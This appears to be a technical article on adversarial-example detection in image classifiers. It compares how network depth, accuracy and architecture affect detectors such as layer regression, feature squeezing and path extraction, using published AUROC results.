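Over 16,500 ImageNet images, κ averaged about 100 for AlexNet, which has 8 layers, and 117 for VGG-19, which has 19. AlexNet's average corresponds to growth by a factor of 1.78 per layer. At that rate, 19 layers would give a κ of about 56,000. VGG-19's average corresponds to a factor of only 1.28 per layer, so κ grew much more slowly per layer in the longer network and reached nearly the same total.

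The attack in this experiment, DeepFool, repeatedly steps towards the nearest class boundary and stops when the label changes. Greater growth across the layers therefore lets the attacker start with a smaller change, instead of making the attack easier to detect. In the worked example, suppose the label changes once the features have moved by 10. The attacker needs an initial change of 0.38 in the 18-layer network and only 0.02 in the 34-layer one. Harmless noise with an initial size of 0.1 grows to 1.2 in the shorter network and 11.6 in the longer one. The attack's final effect is 8 times that of the noise in the shorter network, but smaller than that of the noise in the longer one. If the attacker used an initial change of 0.38 in both networks, the attack's final effect would be 8 times that of the noise in the shorter network and 16 times in the longer one.

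The example probably exaggerates how much noise grows in the longer network. A classifier whose features moved this far under ordinary noise would probably mislabel many noisy images, so training for accuracy should limit that growth. Even so, more growth from layer to layer helps the detector against attackers who use all of a fixed budget, and may hurt it against those who change the image as little as they can.

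### Predicting late features from early ones

A real detector has only the input in front of it, with no clean original to compare. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2025), in *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data*, get around this with a method they call layer regression. It rests on the conjecture that an attack changes the last layer's output more than the first layer's:

‖a_1(x′) − a_1(x)‖_∞ < ‖a_n(x′) − a_n(x)‖_∞

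Here a_i is the output of layer i, x′ is the adversarial version of x, and ‖·‖_∞ is the largest change in any single value.

They derive it from what attacks have in common. An attack keeps the change to the input small while maximising the loss, which moves the output away from the correct label. If the classifier is highly accurate, its output for the clean image is already close to that label, so moving away from the label also means moving away from the original output. The attack therefore maximises the change in the last layer.

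High accuracy matters only at this step of the argument, and less than it seems to. Mumcu and Yilmaz experimented only on clean images that the classifier labelled correctly and adversarial images that misled it. A mediocre classifier also labels the clean images selected this way correctly, though perhaps with less confidence.

The conjecture provides little information about the effect of depth, because it applies to any network with more than one layer and doesn't specify how large the difference is or whether it increases with n. The inequality also depends on the scale of each layer's outputs. Multiplying the first layer's outputs by 100 and dividing the next layer's weights by 100 leaves the classifier's answers unchanged, but makes the left side of the inequality 100 times larger.

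To turn the conjecture into a detector, Mumcu and Yilmaz train a small network to predict late features from early ones. The classifier's own layers already do this perfectly, but they would be useless here, since they reproduce the attack's effect and leave no error. The predictor has to agree with the classifier on clean inputs and yet hardly react to small changes in the early features. For an adversarial input, it then predicts roughly the late features of the original image, while the actual late features have moved. The prediction error is the score:

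s(x) = ‖f(v(x)) − a_{n−1}(x)‖²

The target a_{n−1} is the feature vector. The predictor f has two hidden layers, and its input v(x) combines portions of three earlier layers. f learns only from clean images, and the ImageNet experiments use 40,000 of them.

Mumcu and Yilmaz checked both the conjecture and the method on ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network. They attacked ImageNet images with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and keeps the total change within the budget. To remove the problem of units, they measured the change at each layer as

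‖a(x′) − a(x)‖ / (‖a(x′)‖ + ‖a(x)‖)

which lies between 0 and 1. It was larger at the feature vector than at the first layer, and the prediction error was larger for adversarial images than for clean ones. This supports the conjecture for one network and one attack, but it can't show whether a longer network would widen the gap.

The choice of early layers involves a trade-off. An attack hardly changes the layers closest to the input, which suits the method, but the many layers in between make it difficult to predict the final features from them. Later layers make prediction easier, but the attack has already changed them, so the predicted features shift along with the actual ones and the error stays small. Mumcu and Yilmaz tried four choices of early layers on DeiT, a vision transformer, with CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. PIF, the second attack in the table, concentrates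 its changes in patches of the image.

| Layers given to the predictor | AUROC against PGD | AUROC against PIF |
|---|---|---|
| First attention layer only | 0.697 | 0.744 |
| Layers 5, 6 and 7 | 0.867 | 0.972 |
| Layers 8, 13 and 17 | 0.751 | 0.746 |
| Last attention layer only | 0.567 | 0.521 |

The position of the layers matters, because layers 5 to 7 had an advantage over the first layer alone, while another set of three, layers 8, 13 and 17, did little better than it. Using three layers instead of one may still explain part of the advantage of layers 5 to 7.

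The same trade-off limits how much depth can help this detector. Extra layers may increase the distance between the predicted and the actual features of an adversarial input. They also make clean features harder to predict, which raises the score of clean inputs. The detector improves only if the first effect is larger.

### A few large jumps instead of steady growth

The worked example assumed that every layer contributes equally. *A Few Large Shifts* proposes that most of an attack's growth happens at a small number of places in the network. For two consecutive reading positions, k and k + 1, it measures the growth as

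d_k = ‖z_k(x′) − z_k(x)‖² / D_k

A_k = d_{k+1} / (d_k + 0.0001)

D_k is the number of values at position k, and dividing by it makes layers of different sizes comparable. Because d_k uses squares, an A_k of 4 means the typical change per value has doubled.

The test covered two residual networks (ResNet-18 and ResNet-34) and two plain ones (VGG-11 and VGG-13), each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For each step between positions, a limit was set at three standard deviations above the mean of A_k under three harmless changes (cropping the image, flipping it and adding random noise). On average, 87.5% of attacked images exceeded the limit at one or more steps, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones. The share of attacked images over the limit was nearly 100% for PGD, 94% for the fast gradient sign method, about 80% for AutoAttack (a standard combination of strong attacks) and 76%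 for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

On average, the largest A_k made up 70% of the sum of all A_k. This share overstates how concentrated the growth is, because growth multiplies from step to step rather than adding up. For example, if a network's four steps have values of 8, 2, 2 and 2, the largest is 57% of the sum, but the other three together also multiply the change by 8. The paper doesn't report this share for harmless changes, so their growth may be concentrated too. It describes the hypothesis as dependent on the setting.

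#### What happens in the longer networks

The results include six pairs of networks, each with a shorter and a longer version of the same design on the same dataset. Each table cell lists the shorter network first.

| Networks and dataset | Attacked images over the limit | Share of the largest jump | Usual place of the largest jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and 34, CIFAR-10 | 97.5%, 89.8% | 90%, 76% | Feature vector to logits |
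| ResNet-18 and 34, CIFAR-100 | 83.5%, 84.1% | 60%, 51% | Last stage |
| ResNet-18 and 34, ImageNet | 84.6%, 86.2% | 76%, 71% | Last stage |
| VGG-11 and 13, CIFAR-10 | 95.8%, 96.8% | 67%, 63% | Feature vector to logits |
| VGG-11 and 13, CIFAR-100 | 82.3%, 83.9% | 80%, 78% | Last stage |
| VGG-11 and 13, ImageNet | 84.1%, 81.6% | 53%, 78% | First stage |

The results show no consistent benefit from depth. The longer network had more attacked images over the limit in four pairs, by 0.7 to 1.7 percentage points, and fewer in the other two, by 2.5 and 7.7 points. Each network has its own limits, so these figures compare attacks with harmless changes in the same network, much as the ratio in the worked example does.

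The location of the jumps may explain why. A stage is a group of layers that work at the same image resolution, and the reading positions lie between stages. ResNet-34 has the same four stages as ResNet-18 but more layers in each, and the third stage grows most, from 4 layers to 12. At the invented rates of 1.2 and 1.15, an attack's effect would grow 1.7 times as much as noise over the longer version of that stage and 1.2 times as much over the shorter one. But in ResNet-34 the largest jump usually came in the last stage, which gains only two layers, or at the step from the feature vector to the logits, which is a single layer in both networks.

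If a few jumps account for most of the signal, extra layers help only where they create a new jump or enlarge an existing one. The VGG networks on ImageNet may be an example of an extra layer enlarging a jump. VGG-13 has a second layer in the first stage, where the largest jump usually occurred, and the share of that jump rose from 53% to 78%, but fewer attacked images exceeded the limit.

#### Two scores for a single input

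A_k, like the conjecture behind layer regression, requires the clean original of an input. The detector in *A Few Large Shifts* therefore uses two scores computed from the input alone.

**Recovery testing** works in the opposite direction to layer regression. Small networks, trained on clean images, reconstruct the features at earlier positions from those at the last one. With e_k as the squared error at position k and m as the number of positions, the score is

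RT(x) = (log m − H(q)) · log( (1/m) Σ_k e_k )

where q is the softmax of the errors and H is its entropy. The first factor measures how concentrated the errors are. It is 0 if all positions have the same error, and with four positions it reaches log 4 ≈ 1.39 if one error dwarfs the rest. The second factor measures the average size of the errors.

**Logit-layer testing** covers the final step to the logits, which recovery testing can't check because there is no later layer to reconstruct them from. It slightly alters the image with transformations trained to keep predictions for clean images stable. The score is high if the prediction changes a lot compared with the intermediate features, and higher still if the class probabilities were already uncertain.

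The combined score puts both on a common scale, based on their distribution for clean images, and adds their squares.

The following results are all for static attacks. On CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer residual network, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.999 against the fast gradient sign method and 1.000 against AutoAttack. Its lowest AUROC there was 0.960, against an attack that only queries the classifier's outputs. On ImageNet with DenseNet-121, its AUROC was 0.976 against the fast gradient sign method, 1.000 against PGD and 0.912 against Carli­ni and Wagner's attack. On CIFAR-100, its average AUROC on four smaller networks ranged from 0.973 to 0.990. ResNet-18, which has the fewest layers of the four, had the highest AUROC against PGD, although the networks' designs differ in much more than depth.

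Two further experiments on the 110-layer network help show how useful extra layers are. Removing the concentration factor from recovery testing lowered its average AUROC by only 0.010, while removing the size factor lowered it by 0.100. The detector therefore depends mainly on how large the inconsistencies are, and much less on whether they occur in a few places. In the other experiment, calculating both scores from the 30th of the 56 available positions onward, instead of from the first, raised the combined score's average AUROC slightly, by 0.005, so the first half of the positions added nothing useful to the second.

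### Where should a detector read?

The best place in the network for a detector to read features depends on the attack. Metzen and colleagues detected the fast gradient sign method and its iterative version best from a middle position, where features are already fairly abstract but still have the full resolution of the image. Against DeepFool, which makes smaller changes, a later position worked best.

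Wójcik and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different kind of detector. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it, on clean features at the end of each group of layers. A large reconstruction error means the features are unlike those of clean images. They then trained a classifier to detect attacks from these errors and the size of the compressed features. It relied most on the first group of layers for the fast gradient sign method, while the last two groups were more informative for DeepFool, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack. They attribute this to crude attacks producing abnormal features almost at once, whereas more refined ones keep the features close to normal through several layers.

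For attacks that use repeated gradient steps, Metzen and colleagues favoured the middle of the network and Wójcik and colleagues the end. A difference between their detectors could explain this. Metzen and colleagues' detector is a network with layers of its own, which can process its input further and use fine spatial detail, while Wójcik and colleagues' detector reduces each position to two numbers.

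*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) supports the idea that crude and refined attacks show up in different layers. It used sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, to count the active features in ResNet-18. The fast gradient sign method activated 1.3 times as many features as clean images did at the first layer, but only 1.02 times as many in the last stage. For PGD, the factor stayed between 1.1 and 1.4 up to the third stage, then rose to 2.8 in the last. A detector that counted active features in the last stage would therefore do well against PGD but mostly miss the simpler attack.

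*A Few Large Shifts* describes sudden jumps, while *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* describes a gradual drift from the correct class to the wrong one. Both can be true of the same input, because the first paper measures how much the change grows at each step and the second measures how closely the features resemble each class. A change can grow suddenly in one stage, yet the features may take several more layers to resemble the wrong class more than the correct one. Because middle layers often still favour the correct class, the second paper's method uses a vote among the most reliable of them to predict the original label of an input it has flagged as adversarial.

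Layer regression nearly failed when it predicted from the last layer, but this is consistent with the studies that favour late positions. The method always uses late features as its target, and the experiment varied only the layers from which it predicts them. No single choice of layers fit every case here either. For DeiT, Mumcu and Yilmaz used layers 5 to 7 on CIFAR-100 but layers 8, 13 and 17 on ImageNet. Their general procedure picks three layers at random between one fifth and four fifths of the way through the network.

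A defender who reads only one position in the network has to choose it before knowing the attack. Reading many positions avoids that choice but includes some that carry no signal.

### What to expect from a longer network

If an attacker uses the whole of a fixed budget, and each added layer amplifies the attack's effect more than it amplifies harmless changes, the signal at the end of the network should become clearer with depth. Against an attack that stops at the smallest successful change, the same growth may not help detection and may even hurt it.

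The mixed CIFAR-10 results of Zhao and colleagues fit this pattern, since the longer network helped against the fixed-budget attack but not against the one that seeks the smallest change. They are only weak support, because the networks differed in more than length.

The theory doesn't determine whether the attack's per-layer advantage over harmless noise stays the same as a network gets longer. The Lipschitz product gives only an upper limit, which may be loose. The attack's total growth is similar in AlexNet and VGG-19, which suggests that growth per layer can fall steeply with depth, but these totals don't show what happens to harmless noise in the same networks.

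A direct test would compare the effects of an attack and of random noise of the same size on the feature vector, using one design trained at several depths. It would also measure how well a detector such as layer regression predicts the features of clean images at each depth. The pairs of ResNets and VGGs come closest, but they cover only two depths per design, and the longer network had no consistent advantage.

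## Does the same detector score higher on deeper or more accurate classifiers?

The comparison of paired networks in *A Few Large Shifts* shows where an attack's effect grows, but it doesn't measure how many adversarial inputs a detector catches at each depth. Several research groups have published scores for the same detector on two or more classifiers. In nearly all of these comparisons, the classifiers differ in depth, accuracy and design at once, so it is rarely clear which difference caused a higher score.

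### Extra layers as extra features

Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, attributed a better detection score directly to extra layers. Their detector works out which connections inside the network produced an answer. It starts with the output for the predicted class, whose value is n, and looks at the contributions w_k n_k from the layer before, where n_k is an activation and w_k a weight. It keeps the smallest set K of connections that supplies at least half the value:

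Σ_{k∈K} w_k n_k ≥ 0.5 · n

For example, if an output of 10 receives contributions of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the detector keeps the first two. It then repeats this for each neuron it kept, layer by layer, until it reaches the image. The connections it collects are the image's effective path.

Each class has a path too, which is the union of the paths of all training images of that class that the classifier labels correctly. For each layer l, the detector computes the share of the image's connections S_l that also belong to the path P_l of the predicted class:

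J_l = |S_l ∩ P_l| / |S_l|

A clean image mostly uses connections that are normal for its class, while an adversarial image uses more unfamiliar ones. The detector also computes J_l for the second-ranked class, which is often the true class of an adversarial image. The final score is a weighted sum over the layers, so each extra layer adds two features.

On ImageNet, the AUROC against most attacks was 0.85 to 0.86 for the 8-layer AlexNet and 0.88 to 0.89 for ResNet-50. Qiu and colleagues attributed this to the richer information that more layers provide, but their further tests only partly support that explanation. When they built the path from the last layer backwards, the AUROC stopped improving after three or four layers on AlexNet and within ten on ResNet-50. The deeper network may therefore have a few more useful layers, but about 40 of its 50 layers did not measurably improve the AUROC.

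The extra features also require more training images and can take longer to extract. The weighted sum needed about 100 training images to reach a stable AUROC on AlexNet and about 400 on ResNet-50. A random forest, a more flexible detector, did better on ResNet-50 but needed about 2,500 images. A defender with few examples of attacks might therefore gain less. Extracting a full path took 1.4 seconds on AlexNet and 68 seconds on ResNet-50, although stopping after the useful layers reduced this to less than a second on both.

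ResNet-50 is also much more accurate than AlexNet and has residual connections, so the gain of about 0.03 may not come from depth. The study's highest scores, 0.92 to 0.95, were on LeNet, a five-layer network for handwritten digits. Digits are much easier to classify than ImageNet photographs, and that difference outweighed any benefit from extra layers.

Depth might also matter to a detector that reads no individual layer. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, proposed detecting small perturbations by the shape of the decision boundary. At the boundary point closest to an input with d pixel values, they measured how strongly the boundary bends in each of its d − 1 principal directions, and took the average:

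κ̄ = (κ_1 + κ_2 + … + κ_{d−1}) / (d − 1)

This average tends to be negative near clean images. If an attack has pushed an image just across the boundary, the detector measures the same boundary from the other side, so the sign flips.

Fawzi and colleagues cite earlier theory that the largest curvatures grow exponentially with depth in networks with random weights. This growth need not strengthen the detector's signal, because the detector needs curvature with a consistent sign, which stronger bending in a few directions doesn't guarantee. The bias towards negative curvature appeared in both CIFAR-10 networks that they examined closely, LeNet and the deeper Network in Network. When they projected attacks onto the 200 most curved directions that different images share, the projection had 0.64 of the perturbation's length in LeNet and 0.60 in the deeper network, compared with 0.25 for random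 noise in both. Neither result indicates that depth strengthens the signal.

### Scores too high to compare

ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 are a better pair for studying depth, because they differ mainly in their number of layers. *Adversarial Examples Detection with Enhanced Image Difference Features* (Yin, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tested inputs aimed at each of them. Detection accuracy against three attacks was 99.5%, 98.3% and 99.5% for ResNet-50 and 99.9%, 98.7% and 99.9% for ResNet-152, a lead of 0.4 percentage points for the deeper network each time. There is a clear ceiling effect, since the largest possible lead against two of the attacks was 0.5 points.

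This detector doesn't use signals from inside the classifier, so better signals there can't explain the lead. It sharpens the image's local contrast, keeps only the fine detail and passes the result to a separate network trained to recognise attacks. In the ResNet-152 test, that network was also a ResNet-152, so the detector became deeper along with the classifier.

A detector that takes no information from the classifier can serve as a control, showing whether inputs made for a deeper network are themselves different. Yin and colleagues also trained detectors with the VGG-19 architecture on attacks against VGG-19, then tested them on inputs aimed at ResNet-50 and ResNet-152. Most scores were well below the ceiling. Inputs aimed at ResNet-152 were harder to detect in eight of nine comparisons, and average accuracy fell from 86.4% for ResNet-50 to 78.8% for ResNet-152. The perturbations had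 almost the same Euclidean length for both networks. The choice of classifier can therefore change a detector's score just by changing the adversarial inputs.

A detector that does read the classifier ran into the same ceiling. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, add random noise to an input many times and watch how the logits respond. If y is the predicted class and c another class, the difference in their logits, r_c = z_c − z_y, measures how close c comes to winning. The detector computes the average change in this difference under noise η:

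g_c(x) = average over η of [ r_c(x + η) − r_c(x) ]

The detector subtracts the mean change for clean images with the same pair of classes, then divides by the standard deviation of those changes. It flags the input if the result exceeds a threshold for any class c. Noise partly undoes the attack on an adversarial image and shifts the evidence towards the true class, whereas on a clean image it has no strong tendency to favour one class.

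On ImageNet, this detector caught 99.8% of PGD inputs on both ResNet-18 and ResNet-101, although ResNet-101 had higher clean accuracy (77.0%, compared with 69.2%). The false alarm rate was 0.6% on ResNet-18 and 0.8% on ResNet-101. The detector caught 99.9% on VGG-11 and VGG-16. Inception-v3, the second most accurate of the five networks, had the lowest detection rate (99.6%) and the highest false alarm rate (1.9%).

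The ResNet pair comes close to isolating depth, but the scores are too near 100% to show much difference. In a test with 1,000 attacked images, a 99.8% detection rate means two misses, so a deeper network that halved the misses would gain only one image. A weaker attack would make a difference easier to see, since Roth and colleagues found that detection fell as they weakened the attack, but they ran that test on only one small CIFAR-10 network.

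### Larger versions of one vision model

Two studies compared the small, base and large versions of DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned general image features without labels, and got opposite results. Both bear on whether a larger backbone reacts more strongly to an attack, but neither measured detection of adversarial inputs.

Khan and Krawczyk (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, studied a detector of manufacturing defects. It compares each patch of a photograph with patches from a few images of sound products, and a large distance to the nearest match suggests a defect. The attacker makes sound products look defective and defective ones look sound. AUROC under attack measures the detector's own robustness, meaning how well it still separates defective from sound products. With the small version and four reference images, the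 attack lowered the AUROC from 0.975 to 0.258, and a defence raised it to 0.762.

In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) used the same model family to search a collection of photographs for images of the same place. Their defence reduces each colour channel to three brightness levels and spreads the rounding error over neighbouring pixels. The retrieval score in the table is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. The two retrieval columns under attack give scores for the strongest attack they tried, which was designed to survive changes to the image but was not tailored to this defence.

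| Version | Layers | Parameters | Defect detection under attack, with defence (AUROC) | Retrieval, clean | Retrieval under attack | Retrieval under attack, with dithering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 12 | 22 million | 0.762 | 84.5 | 0.6 | 72.0 |
| Base | 12 | 86 million | 0.680 | 88.2 | 0.9 | 82.8 |
| Large | 24 | 304 million | 0.698 | 88.9 | 1.6 | 88.9 |

Khan and Krawczyk suggest that larger backbones amplify small changes to the input because they have more layers. The layer counts fit this explanation poorly. Most of the loss in AUROC occurs between the small and base versions, which have the same number of layers, and the large version, which has twice as many, does slightly better than the base version. Their measure of how well the system locates a defect falls with each increase in size, from 64.4 to 51.3 to 46.1, but the larger drop is again between the two versions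 of equal depth.

Width is at least as plausible a cause. A patch has 384 feature values in the small version, 768 in the base version and 1,024 in the large one. The defence includes a small network that learns from only four reference images how to repair features, and it had to learn a larger correction for the wider backbones with the same training settings. Khan and Krawczyk also note that earlier work had found the small version best for this kind of defect detection even without an attack.

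In the retrieval study, every version of the model was almost useless under attack, regardless of size, but dithering worked much better on the larger versions. It also lowered performance on clean images by only 0.3 points for the large version, compared with 7.3 for the small one. Belousov and colleagues suggest that larger models are less affected by the speckled patterns that dithering leaves.

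This tolerance could help detectors that compare predictions before and after changing an image, since they need a classifier whose predictions on clean images stay stable under the change. The retrieval scores suggest that the large version is more stable, but Belousov and colleagues used dithering as a defence and did not build a detector on it.

### Three CIFAR-10 classifiers

The best evidence that a detector improves with the classifier's accuracy comes from Roth and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, where the scores had room to differ. The last column shows the results against an attacker who knew about the added noise and prepared for it.

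| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | PGD inputs detected | False alarms | Detected when the attacker knew the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-layer network | 73.5% | 14.5% | 93.8% | 1.4% | 81.3% |
| 7-layer network | 93.8% | 3.9% | 95.0% | 0.8% | 75.5% |
| Wide residual network | 96.2% | 2.6% | 99.1% | 0.2% | 71.4% |

Against the static attack, detection rises and false alarms fall with each step up in classifier accuracy. Roth and colleagues remark that their method seems to improve as models become more complex. But the method performs worse with each step up in accuracy when the attack is detector-aware.

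Even for the static attack, detection gains don't closely track accuracy gains. From the first network to the second, clean accuracy rises by 20.3 points but detection rises by only 1.2. From the second to the third, accuracy rises by 2.4 points and detection by 4.1. The third network also adds residual connections and many more layers, and either could be responsible for the larger detection gain.

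The attack also succeeded less often on the 4-layer network, where it caused errors on about 80% of the images the network had labelled correctly, compared with 96% on the 7-layer network and 97% on the wide residual one. The attack had the same budget on all three, so it may have had less effect on the 4-layer network. Weaker attacks were harder to detect in the same study, which might explain some of that network's lower detection rate.

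A defender cares most about attempts that both mislead the classifier and pass the detector. If the detector misses successful attempts at the same rate as unsuccessful ones, attempts that do both make up about 5.0% of all attempts on the 4-layer network (0.80 × 0.062), 4.8% on the 7-layer network and 0.9% on the wide residual network. By this measure, the first two networks are nearly equal despite their large difference in accuracy, and the wide residual network does clearly better than both.

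### Six classifiers on two datasets

Three networks are too few to establish a pattern. Mumcu and Yilmaz tested six networks, each on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, against seven static attacks. VGG-19, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks, ViT and DeiT are vision transformers, and LeViT combines convolutional layers with transformer attention layers. The table gives the average AUROC over the seven attacks for feature squeezing and layer regression. Feature squeezing compares predictions before and after simplifying the image, and layer regression predicts the features of later layers from those of earlier ones.

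| Classifier | ImageNet accuracy | Feature squeezing | Layer regression | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Feature squeezing | Layer regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 42.6% | 0.17 | 0.98 | 70.5% | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| Inception-v3 | 74.1% | 0.24 | 0.97 | 80.9% | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| LeViT | 76.4% | 0.57 | 0.98 | 83.6% | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 0.30 | 0.97 | 83.2% | 0.35 | 0.98 |
| DeiT | 79.1% | 0.81 | 0.99 | 86.7% | 0.29 | 0.93 |
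| ViT | 84.6% | 0.89 | 0.99 | 85.4% | 0.24 | 0.95 |

The ImageNet results for feature squeezing look like strong evidence for the inheritance argument. The classifiers rank in almost the same order by accuracy and by AUROC, with only LeViT and ResNet-50 swapped. The rank correlation is 0.94, and fewer than 1% of random orderings would match this well.

On CIFAR-100, the rank correlation between accuracy and detection falls to 0.14. DeiT and ViT are again the two most accurate classifiers, but they drop from the top two places for detection to fourth and fifth, while LeViT moves from third to first. VGG-19 is last in both accuracy and detection on both datasets. Without it, the rank correlation is 0.90 on ImageNet and −0.50 on CIFAR-100, so among the five stronger classifiers, higher accuracy tends to go with better detection on ImageNet but worse detection on CIFAR-100.

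VGG-19's position also needs some caution because its ImageNet accuracy of 42.6% is surprisingly low. The shallower VGG-16 reached 73.3% in Roth and colleagues' tests. The way Mumcu and Yilmaz prepared the images or the network may explain the difference.

The problem is clearest with ViT. Its accuracy is nearly the same on the two datasets (84.6% and 85.4%), but the AUROC of feature squeezing drops from 0.89 to 0.24, so a loss of accuracy doesn't explain the drop.

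The reversal isn't peculiar to feature squeezing. Mumcu and Yilmaz also tried a simpler detector that compresses the image as a JPEG file and flags it if the predicted label changes. Its average AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.49 on ViT and rose from 0.61 to 0.91 on LeViT. Because this detector answers only yes or no, its AUROC has a simple form:

AUROC = (share of adversarial inputs flagged + share of clean inputs passed) / 2

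One iterative attack was much harder to undo with compression on the CIFAR-100 ViT than on the ImageNet ViT. The AUROC was 0.87 on ImageNet, so compression must have changed the label of at least 74% of the adversarial images. On CIFAR-100 it was 0.50, so compression changed the labels of adversarial images no more often than those of clean ones.

#### When adversarial inputs look steadier than clean ones

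Most of the feature squeezing scores in the table are below 0.5, so the detector usually rates clean images as more likely to be adversarial than the actual adversarial ones. This can happen when an attack makes the classifier very confident in the wrong answer. The detector relies on changes in the classifier's probabilities, which hardly change when one class has a large lead.

In a two-class classifier, simplifying an adversarial image might reduce the wrong class's lead from 10 to 6 logits. The probability of that class then falls only from 0.99995 to 0.9975, and the feature squeezing score is 0.005. For a clean image whose lead falls from 3 to 2 logits, the probability drops from 0.953 to 0.881 and the score is 0.144. The adversarial image's lead shrinks by four times as many logits, but the clean image looks more suspicious because its score is almost 30 times as high.

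Roth and colleagues found evidence of such overshooting in their 7-layer network. The average distance to the nearest boundary was 0.37 for adversarial images and 0.27 for clean ones. When they added noise, the probability of the true class rose but never became the largest. Their detector can still pick up that rise because it uses the logits, while a detector that only checks whether the label changes would miss it.

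The success of feature squeezing therefore depends on how far an attack goes past the boundary relative to how much the classifier's outputs vary on clean images, and accuracy determines neither. If a defender knew when to reverse the score, VGG-19 on CIFAR-100, the least accurate of the six, would go from the worst result (0.03) to the best (0.97).

#### A detector that works almost everywhere

Layer regression has an average AUROC between 0.97 and 0.99 on every ImageNet classifier tested. It scores 0.98 on VGG-19, even though VGG-19 mislabels more than half of the clean images. The method's assumption that the classifier is highly accurate therefore seems to matter little, at least in tests that leave out the mislabelled images.

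Scores vary a little more on CIFAR-100, where they are lowest for the two most accurate classifiers (0.93 for DeiT and 0.95 for ViT). The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC is −0.94, as strong as the positive correlation for feature squeezing on ImageNet. This does not prove that accuracy hurts detection, because the averages differ by at most 0.07 and much of ViT's loss comes from one attack, ANDA, for which the AUROC is 0.85.

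Mumcu and Yilmaz also chose which layers the detector uses separately for each classifier, after trying several options. On DeiT, changing the layers shifted the AUROC against PGD by up to 0.30, more than four times the gap between the best and worst classifiers in the table. Some of that gap could therefore come from a luckier choice of layers for one classifier than for another.

### What else changes with the classifier?

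Mumcu and Yilmaz tested the six classifiers on different sets of images. They started with 10,000 ImageNet photographs and, for each classifier, kept the clean images it labelled correctly. That left 4,257 for VGG-19 and 8,457 for ViT, so VGG-19 gets at least 4,200 of ViT's clean images wrong. These photographs are probably harder on average, with less confident predictions. Including them would make detection on ViT look worse than on the images both classifiers get right.

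The adversarial images also differ, because only those that misled the classifier counted. For example, suppose 50 of 100 photographs are easy to attack and 50 are hard, and a detector catches 60% of successful attacks on the easy ones and 90% on the hard ones. If every attack on a weak classifier succeeds, the detection rate is 75%. If only the attacks on the easy photographs succeed on a stronger classifier, the rate drops to 60%, even though the detector works equally well on both classifiers and fewer successful attacks go undetected (20 instead of 25).

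The attack's settings can also affect a detector's score more than the choice of classifier does. Roth and colleagues cite an earlier result in which the best combination of feature squeezers caught 64% of PGD inputs on ImageNet at a 5% false alarm rate, using MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, as the classifier. Those two rates imply an AUROC of at least 0.61, while Mumcu and Yilmaz measured 0.53 for feature squeezing against PGD on the larger ResNet-50. When they varied the budget of the attack on ViT from 4 to 128 on the 0–255 brightness scale, feature squeezing's results changed greatly, while layer regression's stayed about the same.

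Mumcu and Yilmaz tested two other detectors that help separate the classifier's effect from the attack's, using 1,000 ImageNet images with VGG-19, ResNet-50 and ViT. One of them, EPS-AD, uses an image-generating model to assess whether an input looks natural, without using the classifier. Its average AUROC was between 0.98 and 0.99 for all three networks, so it detected the attacked images about equally well. The large differences in feature squeezing's scores on these networks (0.17, 0.30 and 0.89) are therefore more likely to come from how the classifiers responded than from visible differences between the images, although EPS-AD's scores are so close to the maximum that they could hide such differences.

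VLAD, the other detector, compares the classifier's answer with that of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. It averaged 0.94 on VGG-19, 0.80 on ResNet-50 and 0.91 on ViT. The best result was on VGG-19, the least accurate classifier, and the three classifiers rank in a different order than they do with feature squeezing or layer regression.

Changing the dataset to CIFAR-100 also changes the classifiers, which have different trained weights and choose among 100 classes instead of 1,000. The photographs are only 32 pixels wide, so they are usually enlarged for designs made for larger images. An enlarged photograph contains little fine detail, so simplifying it should hardly change the classifier's answer. This should help feature squeezing by lowering the scores of clean images, but detection on ViT and DeiT still collapsed, so low resolution alone is a poor explanation. Differences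 in training or in the effect of the attacks may matter more, but the experiment can't separate them.

### One network at different stages of training

Tracking one network through training avoids most of these problems, because its depth, design and dataset stay fixed while its accuracy rises. Qiu and colleagues did this with a residual network and measured how much the effective paths of different classes overlapped.

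Early in training, the paths became more alike. Later the network used fewer connections overall, and the classes began to rely on more distinct sets of weights. In the last phase, accuracy kept rising as the overlap in weights kept falling. Qiu and colleagues concluded that the late gains in accuracy came mainly from this specialisation.

This is encouraging for their detector, which depends on different classes using different paths. If an adversarial image has to activate part of a wrong class's path, more distinct paths should make that easier to detect. A version of the detector based on weights worked as well on AlexNet as the usual one based on connections. But the training experiment used only clean images, and the overlap between classes' paths doesn't show which path an attacked image takes. An attack on the fully trained network might activate more of the wrong class's path, which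 would raise the detector's similarity score.

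## Do transformers and vision-language models make detection easier?

A defender can use a newer model as the base classifier, where its internal signals might reveal attacks more clearly than an older network's would. A newer model can also serve as an outside guard that screens images before they reach another classifier, perhaps an old and weak one. Only the first use tests the inheritance argument, because a better base classifier doesn't help an outside guard, except perhaps by changing what attacks look like.

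### What changes inside a transformer

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, and each layer produces feature maps, which are grids of numbers recording where each filter responded. A vision transformer instead splits the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a patch token. With patches of that size, a 224-by-224-pixel image gives 196 patch tokens. Most designs add a class token, which starts out the same for every image and gathers information from the patches layer by layer. The final classification step uses only this token.

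Tokens exchange information through attention. Each token i has a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i, and the weight it gives to token j is

a_ij = softmax over j of ( q_i · k_j / √d )

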